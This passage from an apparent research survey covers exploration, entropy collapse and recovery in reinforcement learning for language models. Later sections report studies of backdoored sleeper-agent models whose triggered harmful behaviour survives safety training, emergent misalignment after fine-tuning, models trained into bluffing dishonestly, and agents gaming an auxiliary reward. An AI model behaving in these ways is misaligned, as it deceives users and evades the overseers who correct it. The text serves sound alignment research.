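| Before training | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the original model is better for someone who wants seven or more, because it can still find both solutions.

Training could directly optimize pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single answer is correct. For $k=8$, this factor is 6.9 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time and 0.66 for one it solves 30% of the time, so training shifts towards the harder problem. The model still can't learn from a group in which every answer is wrong.

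A model is also more likely to succeed by luck when $k$ is high. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. It is therefore worth reading the reasoning behind correct answers as well as counting them.

### The case for narrowing

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem ($k=1$), but the base models solved more once $k$ reached the hundreds. Problems that only the trained model solved made up at most 1% of the AIME problems and of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even with up to 1,024 samples per problem. On this evidence, the training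 mainly made the models better at using methods they already had, and the models lost some of those methods in the process.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning does not narrow what a model can find. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning stayed clearly ahead of their base models up to $k=16$, while the gap narrowed for a model of 1.5 billion. But sixteen samples are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) challenges that claim more directly, reporting that much longer training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve.

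### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model may also fail a problem because it runs out of tokens before giving an answer. To examine this, Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared each of 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with its base model. All the base models were thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

Let $f$ be the share of answers that a model finishes within the token limit, and $r$ the share of finished answers that are correct. Its pass@1 is $f \times r$. If training changes these shares to $f'$ and $r'$, the gain is

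$$f'r' - fr = \underbrace{(f'-f)\,r'}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f\,(r'-r)}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

For instance, if training raises the share of attempts that finish from 60% to 90%, and the share of finished attempts that are correct from 50% to 55%, pass@1 rises by 19.5 points. The increase in finished attempts accounts for 16.5 of those points, and the increase in reliability accounts for the other 3.

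Yang's third part, reach, comes from problems where the base model finished all eight answers and got them all wrong. It equals the trained model's score on those problems minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight answers and got them all wrong, averaged over the whole test. The subtraction is needed because eight wrong answers can be bad luck, as a model with a 5% success rate gets all eight wrong 66% of the time.

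On physics problems, at the token limit used in each model's training, the average gains were:

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 whose base model nearly always finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |
| All 20 | +1.7 points | +2.6 points |

Reach averaged 0.3 points and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics tests. Under tighter limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. Much of this was ability the base models already had. On one group of problems where the trained models did better under the 4,000-token limit, the base models scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68, but the base models scored 0.80 when given 64,000 tokens.

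Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base model got another 56 attempts at each of 121 of these problems and solved 87. After further sampling and reading, only five of the 144 still showed a real difference in physics between the two models.

These figures depend partly on how Yang defines reach. The definition excludes any problem that the base model never solved if it left even one answer unfinished. Excluded problems provided about a tenth of the gain for models whose base usually finished and a third for the others. Given 64,000 tokens, the base models still solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the trained models got right. If excluded problems counted, the reach of ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL trained for 3,000 steps, would be 6.7 points. ProRL v2 also produced two of the five real physics wins. Long training may therefore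 extend a model's abilities somewhat, although across 16 of the released models, training length had almost no correlation with a stricter measure of reach.

In Yang's comparison, with eight answers per problem, the base models solved 85% of the physics problems the trained models solved, and the trained models solved 83% of those the base models solved. That suggests little net loss with eight answers, but it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning loses rare methods, because Yue and colleagues' claim concerns hundreds of answers per problem.

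### A case where training found more

In *AuxSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) obtained a much clearer expansion on a different task. They trained models to write formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. These specifications state exactly what a program must do. After a 27-billion-parameter model had learned from about 19,500 examples, reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on 300 test problems from 18.7% to 65.7%.

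With up to 256 samples per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its predecessor did not, and missed one that its predecessor solved. The trained model solved 88.2% of the problems with only eight samples, more than the 85.7% its predecessor solved with 256. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

The predecessor might still have solved some of the 33 problems with more attempts. If it has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, it fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning could have made such rare successes common without creating a new ability. Within 256 samples, though, the trained model solves more problems. The acceptance test is also imperfect, since it relies on test cases and other language models as judges. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90.

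One likely reason for the different result is the reward. Wang and colleagues gave each failed attempt partial credit according to where it first failed. For example, a specification that didn't compile earned 0.1, one that compiled but failed its tests earned 0.2, and one that passed every check earned 1. In 37% of the groups for writing specifications, no rollout passed every check, so the model would have learned nothing from a right-or-wrong reward. With partial credit, scores differed between rollouts in 88% of those groups. The model also practised repairing its own failed attempts using error messages or comments from the judges, which provided information that a final score does not.

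The task and the starting model probably mattered too. Before this training, the 27-billion-parameter model had a pass@4 of only 14.3% on the specification task, so it had much to learn. The models in Yang's comparison had already learned long mathematical reasoning before reinforcement learning, often from the output of stronger models. Training length explains less, because Wang and colleagues made only one pass through their 13,637 tasks.

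These differences occur together, so the published comparisons can't show how much each one contributes. A better test would be to train the same starting model on the same problems with and without partial credit, save checkpoints during training, and compare them at large $k$ with enough tokens for each attempt to finish.

### Why entropy falls

Many researchers blame narrowing on entropy collapse, a rapid fall in policy entropy while the reward is still below what the model could reach. At a given position in the text, entropy is

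$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of token $a$. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Raising the more likely token to 95% lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the less likely one to 20% increases it to 0.50.

Reinforcement learning can therefore move entropy in either direction. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that, under a simplifying assumption, the average change from one update is proportional to

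$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big],$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage and $L(a)$ is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have positive advantages. This is common in a model that already knows roughly how to solve the problems, because its most likely choices are often right. Some loss of entropy is thus a normal result of learning.

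Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve relating entropy $H$ to the test score $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.7$, chosen here for illustration, the score is 0.43 at an entropy of 1, 0.54 at 0.5 and 0.60 at zero. The curve predicts that the score can't rise above 0.60, because entropy can't fall below zero.

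The curve only describes how entropy and the score changed together in ordinary runs. A third factor, such as how strongly each update favours the current best answers, could both lower entropy and stop the score from improving. If entropy itself limits the score, keeping it higher should lead to better results.

Other evidence has the same limitation. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions and words that direct the reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to appear where entropy is high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapses more severely also have less accurate confidence in their answers. Neither correlation shows that raising entropy would solve the problem. Yang even cites earlier work in which deliberately reducing entropy reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement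 learning.

### Methods that preserve entropy

The simplest way to preserve entropy is to add it to the objective as a bonus. Because a language model chooses from a very large number of tokens, the bonus can also encourage nonsense. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the bonus mainly where the model is uncertain between plausible next tokens, and adds a penalty if entropy at these positions falls too low.

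The method was tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five mathematics benchmarks. When the most common of several answers was scored, it averaged 41.6, compared with 35.5 for GRPO. The average accuracy of individual answers rose less, from 30.3 with GRPO to 32.7. On that measure, the method was only 0.3 points better than the best alternative, which adjusts the entropy bonus during training.

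Other methods change the clipping rule. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a set limit, commonly 20% in either direction per update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets the probabilities of unlikely but useful tokens grow faster. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common rounding step in training software has roughly the opposite effect, because tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower one less often. The rounding can therefore reduce a run's entropy even though it isn't part of the intended algorithm.

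Petrenko and colleagues propose two remedies. REPO adjusts the advantages to keep entropy near a target, and ADAPO adjusts the clipping limits during the run. Models trained with these methods performed better and remained easier to train on a new task. They also found that the entropy a run maintained throughout training predicted its accuracy better than its final entropy did. Runs that differed in entropy only during the last steps performed about equally well.

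This looks like path dependence, with early variety leading to a better final policy. But much of the evidence compares algorithms that differ in more than their entropy. A direct test would be to raise entropy early in a run, then stop raising it and see whether the benefit lasts.

### Does an early entropy boost last?

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. One run used ordinary GRPO for all 1,000 steps. The other two added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, one to the training objective and the other to the reward, and then used ordinary GRPO for the remaining 500.

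Both bonuses raised entropy while they were applied, but the extra variety brought no lasting improvement. Once the bonuses were removed, the runs went back to behaving like the ordinary run. They lagged slightly behind it at first and ended with no better accuracy.

This is useful evidence because the researchers changed entropy instead of just observing it. But it comes from one run per condition, with one bonus strength and one model. It also provides little evidence about keeping entropy up for the whole run, as Petrenko and colleagues recommend, or about applying a bonus only at important positions. Jia and colleagues conclude only that raising entropy was not enough in their setting.

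They also question the evidence for a general link between entropy and accuracy. The usual graphs average about a dozen runs (11 in Cui and colleagues' work and 12 in their own), but entropy changes quite differently from one method to another.

### The sharpness factor

Jia and colleagues suggest looking instead at how strongly training separates better answers from worse ones. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a better answer over a worse one by

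$$e^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{r^+ - r^-}{\beta},$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the rewards of the two answers. They call $\kappa$ the sharpness factor. If a model is correct 2% of the time, $\kappa=1$ would raise this to about 5%, and $\kappa=5$ to about 75%. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.001$, $\kappa$ is 1,000, and the odds grow by a factor of about $10^{434}$.

In runs with $\kappa$ equal to 5,000, 2,000 and 200, higher values made progress stop earlier, but the lowest gave worse final performance, so weaker sharpening isn't always better.

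The ideal policy alone can't easily explain these differences. Even at $\kappa=200$, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by about $10^{87}$, which leaves practically no wrong answers if the model has any chance of being right. The size of the updates toward that policy is a more plausible explanation, so Jia and colleagues also measure an effective sharpness, the change in log-odds between a group's best and worst answers after a single update. They changed the reward sizes and the penalty between runs, so the comparison can't show that $\kappa$ itself caused the earlier plateaus.

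### Sharing a fixed reward

Reward budgeting gives each problem a total reward of 1, which its correct rollouts share equally. The program then subtracts the group average as usual, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, the advantages are:

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Reward budgeting, correct | Reward budgeting, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
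| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.02 | −0.13 |

Under GRPO, the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers is the same whether one answer is correct or seven are. Reward budgeting cuts that difference to one-seventh when seven are correct, so training does less to reinforce an answer the model already gets right.

Jia and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, groups of eight and no clipping, the average update follows the gradient of

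$$\sum_{m=1}^{7}\frac{1-(1-p)^m}{m},$$

where $p$ is the success rate. Each numerator is the formula for pass@m, so the method in effect trains for a weighted sum of pass@1 to pass@7. Raising a success rate of 2% by a small amount counts about six times as much as raising a rate of 90% by the same amount.

Adding reward budgeting to six existing methods raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five mathematics and physics benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.7 points. With GRPO, for example, the average rose from 59.9 to 66.5. A smaller Llama model gained 2.9 to 5.8 points. In the Qwen runs, entropy was usually lower with reward budgeting than without it, and two variants of DAPO designed to preserve entropy scored below ordinary DAPO. Removing the penalty for diverging from the reference model changed GRPO's average by only 0.4 points, so this change can't account for the gain from reward budgeting.

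The consistency across methods is encouraging, but several benchmarks are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points means three more problems solved. The main results also have no margins of error. Jia and colleagues describe the Qwen scores as averages over eight answers per problem, but every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems. That would be unlikely if the scores were such averages, so it isn't clear what they measure.

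The model improved while its entropy fell further, which is evidence that low entropy alone doesn't explain an early plateau. Lower sharpness may not have caused the improvement, since the new reward also shifts training towards harder problems. The results cover at most eight answers per problem, so they don't establish whether the model keeps methods that it would find only in hundreds of attempts. Like GRPO, reward budgeting skips any group in which every answer is wrong, so the model would still learn nothing from 85% of the groups for a problem with a 2% success rate.

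## Can further training undo an early wrong direction?

Whether further training can undo an early wrong direction depends on how the earlier training has affected the model. The model may now hardly ever produce the better behaviour. It may still produce that behaviour but get no evidence that it is better. Or the network may have lost some of its ability to change, in which case good data help little without a measure such as the network resets described earlier.

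Correct feedback from outside the model often restores good behaviour when more of the same training does not. But some models recover without a change to their training, and others keep a bad habit even after training meant to remove it.

### When the model grades its own answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a language model on problems without known answers. The model answers each problem several times, and a program rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. If five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, the program rewards 12 even if 15 is correct. With enough training, the model may give 12 every time.

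Common exploration terms can keep the right answer among the samples, but they can't overturn a wrong majority. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved this for a single problem. The majority reward depends only on how often each answer occurs, and exploration terms such as an entropy bonus or a bonus for rare answers also treat all answers alike. Under such rules, the average updates never change the order of the answers' probabilities. To overtake 12, the answer 15 would first have to become equally likely, but the two would then get identical updates and stay equally likely.

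Hwang and Hwang also calculated how strong the exploration must be. Their simplest case has $n$ possible answers, and the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. A term of strength $c$ pulls the policy towards giving every answer the same probability.

- If $c < 1/n$, the model almost always commits to the answer that was most likely at the start.
- If $c > n/(4(n-1))$, the probabilities become equal, even if the model began by giving one answer nearly every time.
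- Between these limits, the outcome depends on the start. If the leading answer has a share $M$ below one half and the others are equally likely, the model avoids committing only if $c > \frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$.

With ten answers, the limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. Exploration has to be stronger if it starts later. Preventing commitment takes a strength of 0.18 when the leading answer has a 20% share, 0.23 at 30%, and 0.28 at 50% or more. In this model, strong exploration can undo even a complete collapse, but the resulting policy picks answers at random.

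To test this, Hwang and Hwang used a small language model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter. They slowly raised the strength of exploration, and in all four runs the collapsed model began to vary its answers again at or very near the predicted strength.

They also trained a model on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that its most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, ordinary TTRL had collapsed on 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess, while adding a bonus for rare answers kept this below 2%. The bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0%, but it raised pass@1 only from 35.4% to 36.5%, while ordinary TTRL raised it to 48.1%. That is about the score expected if the model had settled on its original most common answer to each problem.

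A separate model trained to judge reasoning then chose one of 32 answers to each problem. It chose correctly 56.9% of the time with answers from the model trained with the bonus, and 52.6% with answers from the model trained without it. The bonus had preserved correct answers that the judging model could find. But the judging model did best with answers from the untrained model, choosing correctly 60.3% of the time.

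### How a collapse spreads between problems

The proof considers each problem separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. In the single-letter test, some collapsed questions switched to a different leading letter, which the proof would rule out for an isolated question.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how shared weights could cause this. The model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. On problem $i$, the log-odds of + are

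$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem and $v$ affects all of them. The shared part might be a preference for short answers or for a particular letter, and $\lambda$ is its strength. With three sampled answers per update, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of +. This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves towards its current majority.

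Each update averages over the $N$ problems, so the part specific to one problem, $u_i$, learns at a rate proportional to $1/N$. The shared part, $v$, receives contributions from every problem, so its rate doesn't fall with $N$. If the model leans one way on half the problems and the other way on the rest, their contributions to $v$ cancel. But a small chance imbalance grows while the model is undecided, which here means that its leading answer to each problem has less than about 79% probability. With more problems, the model takes longer to decide on each one, so the imbalance has more time to grow. If it grows enough, the model gives the same answer to every problem, and its reward for agreeing with itself approaches the maximum while its accuracy falls.

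In Ding's simulations, the model collapses when $\lambda^2 N \ln(F^*/F(a))$ exceeds about 2.6, where $N$ is the number of problems, $a$ is the size of the initial log-odds, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and leading answers that start at a probability of 62%, the model collapses with more than about 500 problems. If they start at 73%, the limit is about 4,500. This could explain an earlier finding, cited by Ding, that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more.

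In a small Transformer (the type of network behind most language models), removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were correct no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. Rewarding a varied mix of answers across problems controlled the original imbalance, but another shared pattern then became unstable and accuracy still suffered.

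### When good behaviour stops appearing

A model can also fail to recover when the task reward is correct. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The agents had up to 50 steps to complete a task and earned 10 points if they did. Wang also added a reward for improvements in predicting what the agent would observe next, which could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1.

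GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the prediction reward had a much larger effect than its size suggested. When every attempt in a group fails, the task rewards are the same, so small differences in the prediction reward can determine the advantages. Prediction rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give practically the same advantages as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth therefore didn't prevent the collapse.

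The agents learned to make their surroundings easy to predict. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent made perfect predictions but completed no tasks. It visited 1.25 locations per attempt and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21% for a healthy agent.

The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate peaked at 34% at step 25, began to fall at around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Wang tried several ways to prevent or reverse the collapse:

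| Change to training | When | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | Throughout | 49.5% |
| No division by the standard deviation | From the start | 51.6% |
| Skip groups in which every attempt fails | From the start | 39.6% |
| Fade out the prediction reward quickly | Before the decline | 40.1% |
| Fade out the prediction reward slowly | Still present when the decline began | 0% |
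| Stop dividing by the standard deviation | 70 steps after success first reached zero | 0% |
| Continue unchanged for 120 steps (1.7-billion-parameter agent) | After the collapse | 0% |

Wang concludes that the damage becomes irreversible only after the decline begins. The results fit this but leave the exact point uncertain, because no run switched to the safer method soon after the decline began. Most conditions also had only one run. In the 50 training steps after the late switch, the agent failed all 352 evaluation games. A success rate much above 1% is therefore unlikely, but the rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

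The environment would still have rewarded a completed task correctly throughout the collapse, but outside feedback can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. The failed rescues involved removing or weakening the misleading reward, or simply waiting, and they left the agent to rediscover successful behaviour by itself.

More varied choices did not help either. Policy entropy rose again after the collapse, but success stayed at zero. The temporary entropy bonuses discussed earlier also brought no lasting gain. Exploration worked better in Hwang and Hwang's letter test because choosing evenly among ten letters gives the right one a 10% chance. Random choices almost never succeed in a task that needs many correct choices in a row, like the chain of rooms described earlier.

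A better rescue test would train the collapsed agent on examples of completed tasks. If it recovered, it had probably been stuck because it no longer produced successful attempts. If it learned much more slowly than a fresh copy of the base model, its network had probably lost some of its ability to change.

### A warning before the collapse

Wang also devised a rule that warns of collapse when policy entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached at least 95%, and attempts last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then tested the rule on 14 others. Three of these collapsed, and the rule gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps beforehand. It also raised one alarm among the 11 runs that had looked healthy during training.

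The combination matters because falling entropy can also be a sign of progress. One agent's entropy dropped to 0.04 just before its success rate rose from 28% to 59%.

A 13-step warning may still come too late to take preventive measures before success declines. Wang counts the steps to the point where success settled near zero, but in the main 4-billion-parameter run the decline began about 40 steps before success reached zero. The rule also doesn't cover a different kind of collapse that Wang found in 8-billion-parameter agents, whose attempts did not run to the maximum length.

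### Recovery without a change in training

One of those 8-billion-parameter agents recovered by itself. These agents learned to predict observations through a separate training objective, so accurate predictions earned no reward. Wang trained three of them with different random seeds. One failed every evaluation game for 130 steps, and another fell from 72% success to zero at around step 85. The third scored zero in three consecutive evaluations, then recovered and finished with 85.0% success in a 140-game test, compared with 45.0% for ordinary training.

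The recovered agent may never have completely stopped succeeding. Each of the three evaluations had 32 games, and an agent with a 2% success rate would fail all 96 about 14% of the time. If so, continued training could have reinforced its occasional successes.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied recovery in a more controlled setting. They gave a language model logic puzzles with facts, rules and a statement, and asked whether the statement follows. On puzzles where it doesn't follow, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, which always pays $b$. Or it can give the honest answer with a list of everything that does follow, which pays $r$ if a program finds the list correct. If the lists are correct with probability $p$, honesty pays better on average when

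$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Suppose the lists are correct 77% of the time and $r$ is 1.23 times $b$. Honesty then earns an average reward of about $0.95b$, compared with $b$ for bluffing, so training at first favours bluffing. But training also makes the lists more accurate, and once about 81% are correct, honesty earns more. The model recovers if it still gives honest answers often enough at that point.

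At a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers in four runs with a real checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. Four comparison runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Better lists therefore received no extra reward, and all four runs collapsed. At a ratio of 0.80, even the runs with a real checker collapsed.

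On harder puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.92, honesty fell to 4–15% by step 40 but rose to 20–47% by step 160. A steep decline is therefore not always permanent. Honesty could rise again in these runs because they still contained enough honest attempts for the checker to reward.

The runs that collapsed at lower ratios ended with at most 3% of answers honest. Bottman and Oblomkov consider the collapse permanent if honest attempts disappear before they become worthwhile. More of the same training doesn't help at that stage, because the reward still discourages the few remaining attempts on average. Their evidence comes from runs of about 100 to 160 steps, and it doesn't rule out recovery with a different reward or added examples of honest answers.

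The order of training also mattered. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model for 200 steps, rewarding only valid proofs and lists, and then switched to the payoffs that had caused the steep decline. After another 160 steps, 78% to 82% of answers in these runs were honest, compared with 20% to 47% in runs that used those payoffs from the start. The early training made the lists more accurate and reduced the initial pull towards bluffing. However, these runs also had more training in total.

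### How firmly do trained dispositions hold?

Training can also give a model a disposition, a tendency that affects its behaviour well beyond the training task. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known evidence that a harmful disposition can survive correction. They trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved harmfully only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt (*Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025).

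This behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce harmful behaviour and train the model to avoid it. Adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, which made the harmful behaviour harder to detect.

Good behaviour never appeared in the collapsed household agents, so they didn't recover. A sleeper agent can keep its harmful behaviour for a similar reason. If safety training never includes the trigger, the model behaves well throughout and there is nothing to correct. The sleeper-agent experiment shows that such behaviour can survive when someone plants it deliberately, but not how often ordinary training creates it.

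A disposition without a trigger can be much easier to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 coding requests that contained security flaws, using data adapted from Hubinger and colleagues. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice in other fields had similar results. For example, after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, a model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

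After the insecure-code training, fine-tuning on 200 good examples, one for every 30 in the original harmful dataset, fully suppressed the misalignment in the team's tests. Good examples unrelated to alignment could also reverse it. The insecure code had caused less misalignment than the bad advice, so it may have been an easier case.

In this kind of correction, the examples supply the better behaviour, so the model doesn't have to find it by itself. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. It would be useful to try reversing those models with good examples and, separately, with corrected rewards. If only the examples worked, the models probably no longer gave enough good answers for the rewards to reinforce.

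In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to reduce ten common failures in ordinary open models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods and refined them for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

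For all ten failures, the leading method improved on the original model in a test the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and general ability stayed largely intact. Most of the methods also reduced the failures in conversations of up to five turns. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Good performance on the examples used for correction is therefore weak evidence that a broader disposition has changed.

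Chen and colleagues' results show that small amounts of training can reduce many existing failures. They provide less evidence about dispositions that someone has planted or hidden behind a trigger. Tests run soon after training also can't show whether the improvement would survive further fine-tuning.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Good dispositions may be easy to reverse too. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues argue that language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They took checkpoints from successive stages of training, then trained earlier checkpoints on data from later stages and later checkpoints on data from earlier stages. Training later checkpoints on earlier data produced a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tested.

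They also found that safety-trained models quickly returned to their earlier behaviour when further fine-tuning pushed against the safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the explanation, which is that pretraining has a much stronger influence on the model because it uses far more data than alignment training. The summary also reports that more deeply aligned models reverted faster and that larger models rebounded more strongly, with a steeper decline at first and a slower one later.

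The comparison of the two directions uses different datasets, so a lower loss might partly mean that the earlier data are easier to fit. The rebound is more direct evidence that safety training can leave the old behaviour easy to restore. But the model rebounds toward its pretrained behaviour, which is not necessarily its most recent harmful behaviour. If a model has learned a bad disposition through brief fine-tuning, the same rebound might help to remove it.

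### Has the disposition gone, or is it only hidden?

The rapid reversal of emergent misalignment makes sense if fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies that the model already has. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined patterns of internal activity, called features, in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and rule-breaking characters, and weakened some related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

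Directly changing single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. Vetter and colleagues traced the features to recurring stories in pretraining text about villains, domination and harmful agency. Normal models have these features too, so on this account a few hundred good examples probably make a harmful character less active without erasing it. Testing whether the corrected model takes on that character more easily than a model that never had the harmful fine-tuning would be more useful than testing whether the character is gone.

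Training can also hide good behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They later applied it to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one puzzle where the statement followed and one where it didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models had stopped giving honest answers but still represented the difference between the two kinds of puzzle.

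Blocking a harmful feature doesn't always block the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares several attempts to prevent harmful dispositions during fine-tuning. In earlier work, a penalty on misalignment features stopped working by the second pass through the data because the model learned another way to produce the behaviour. A penalty on one direction in the model's internal activity failed for a similar reason. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, the researchers removed a set of directions completely during training, and the misalignment did not return on the second pass. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only whether a barrier holds while harmful training continues, so it doesn't show whether correction can erase a disposition the model already has.

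Relearning speed can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. Suppose one corrected model still gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand, and another one time in a million. A test of 100 answers would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time for the first model and almost always for the second. If each harmful training example raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 0.01, the first model would need about 550 examples to reach a 20% rate of harmful answers, and the second about 1,240.

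To test whether correction fully undoes harmful training, researchers could train one model on harmful examples and then correct it, and give another only the corrective training. They could then fine-tune both on the same harmful examples and count how many each needs to reach a given rate of harmful answers. If the first model needed fewer, that would be evidence that the earlier harmful training still had an effect. Comparing the first model only with the original model would be misleading, because the corrective training might itself change how quickly a model learns.

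Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a safety-trained model might learn harmful behaviour quickly because it is returning to its pretrained state, even if it never had harmful fine-tuning. Slow relearning can make it look as if the harmful behaviour is gone when the network may have just become worse at learning anything new. Measuring how quickly both models learn a harmless task would help detect this. Even equal relearning speeds would not rule out a sleeper agent's hidden rule, because the harmful examples might never include its trigger.

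## When is it better to go back or start again?

If more of the same training won't fix a run, developers can start again from random weights or return to an earlier checkpoint and continue differently. If they expect trouble, they can also train several copies from the start. The best choice depends on whether chance caused the failure and how early the run went wrong.

### What a restart can fix

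If each run fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others, two runs both fail 9% of the time, and five all fail with probability $0.3^5 = 0.0024$, or about 1 in 400. Training one run at a time until one succeeds takes 1.4 runs on average. Mei and colleagues' remedy for fast policy-gradient methods relies on the same arithmetic.

If the objective or the data causes the failure, all five runs fail and the developers have paid five times as much. A single failure looks the same in both cases, but repeated failures help to tell them apart. For example, the developers might start with a 10% suspicion that their setup can't work at all, and otherwise expect 30% of runs to fail. After $n$ failures in a row, the probability that the setup is at fault is

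$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^n},$$

which is 27% after one failure, 55% after two and 80% after three. By then it makes more sense to change something than to try another random seed.

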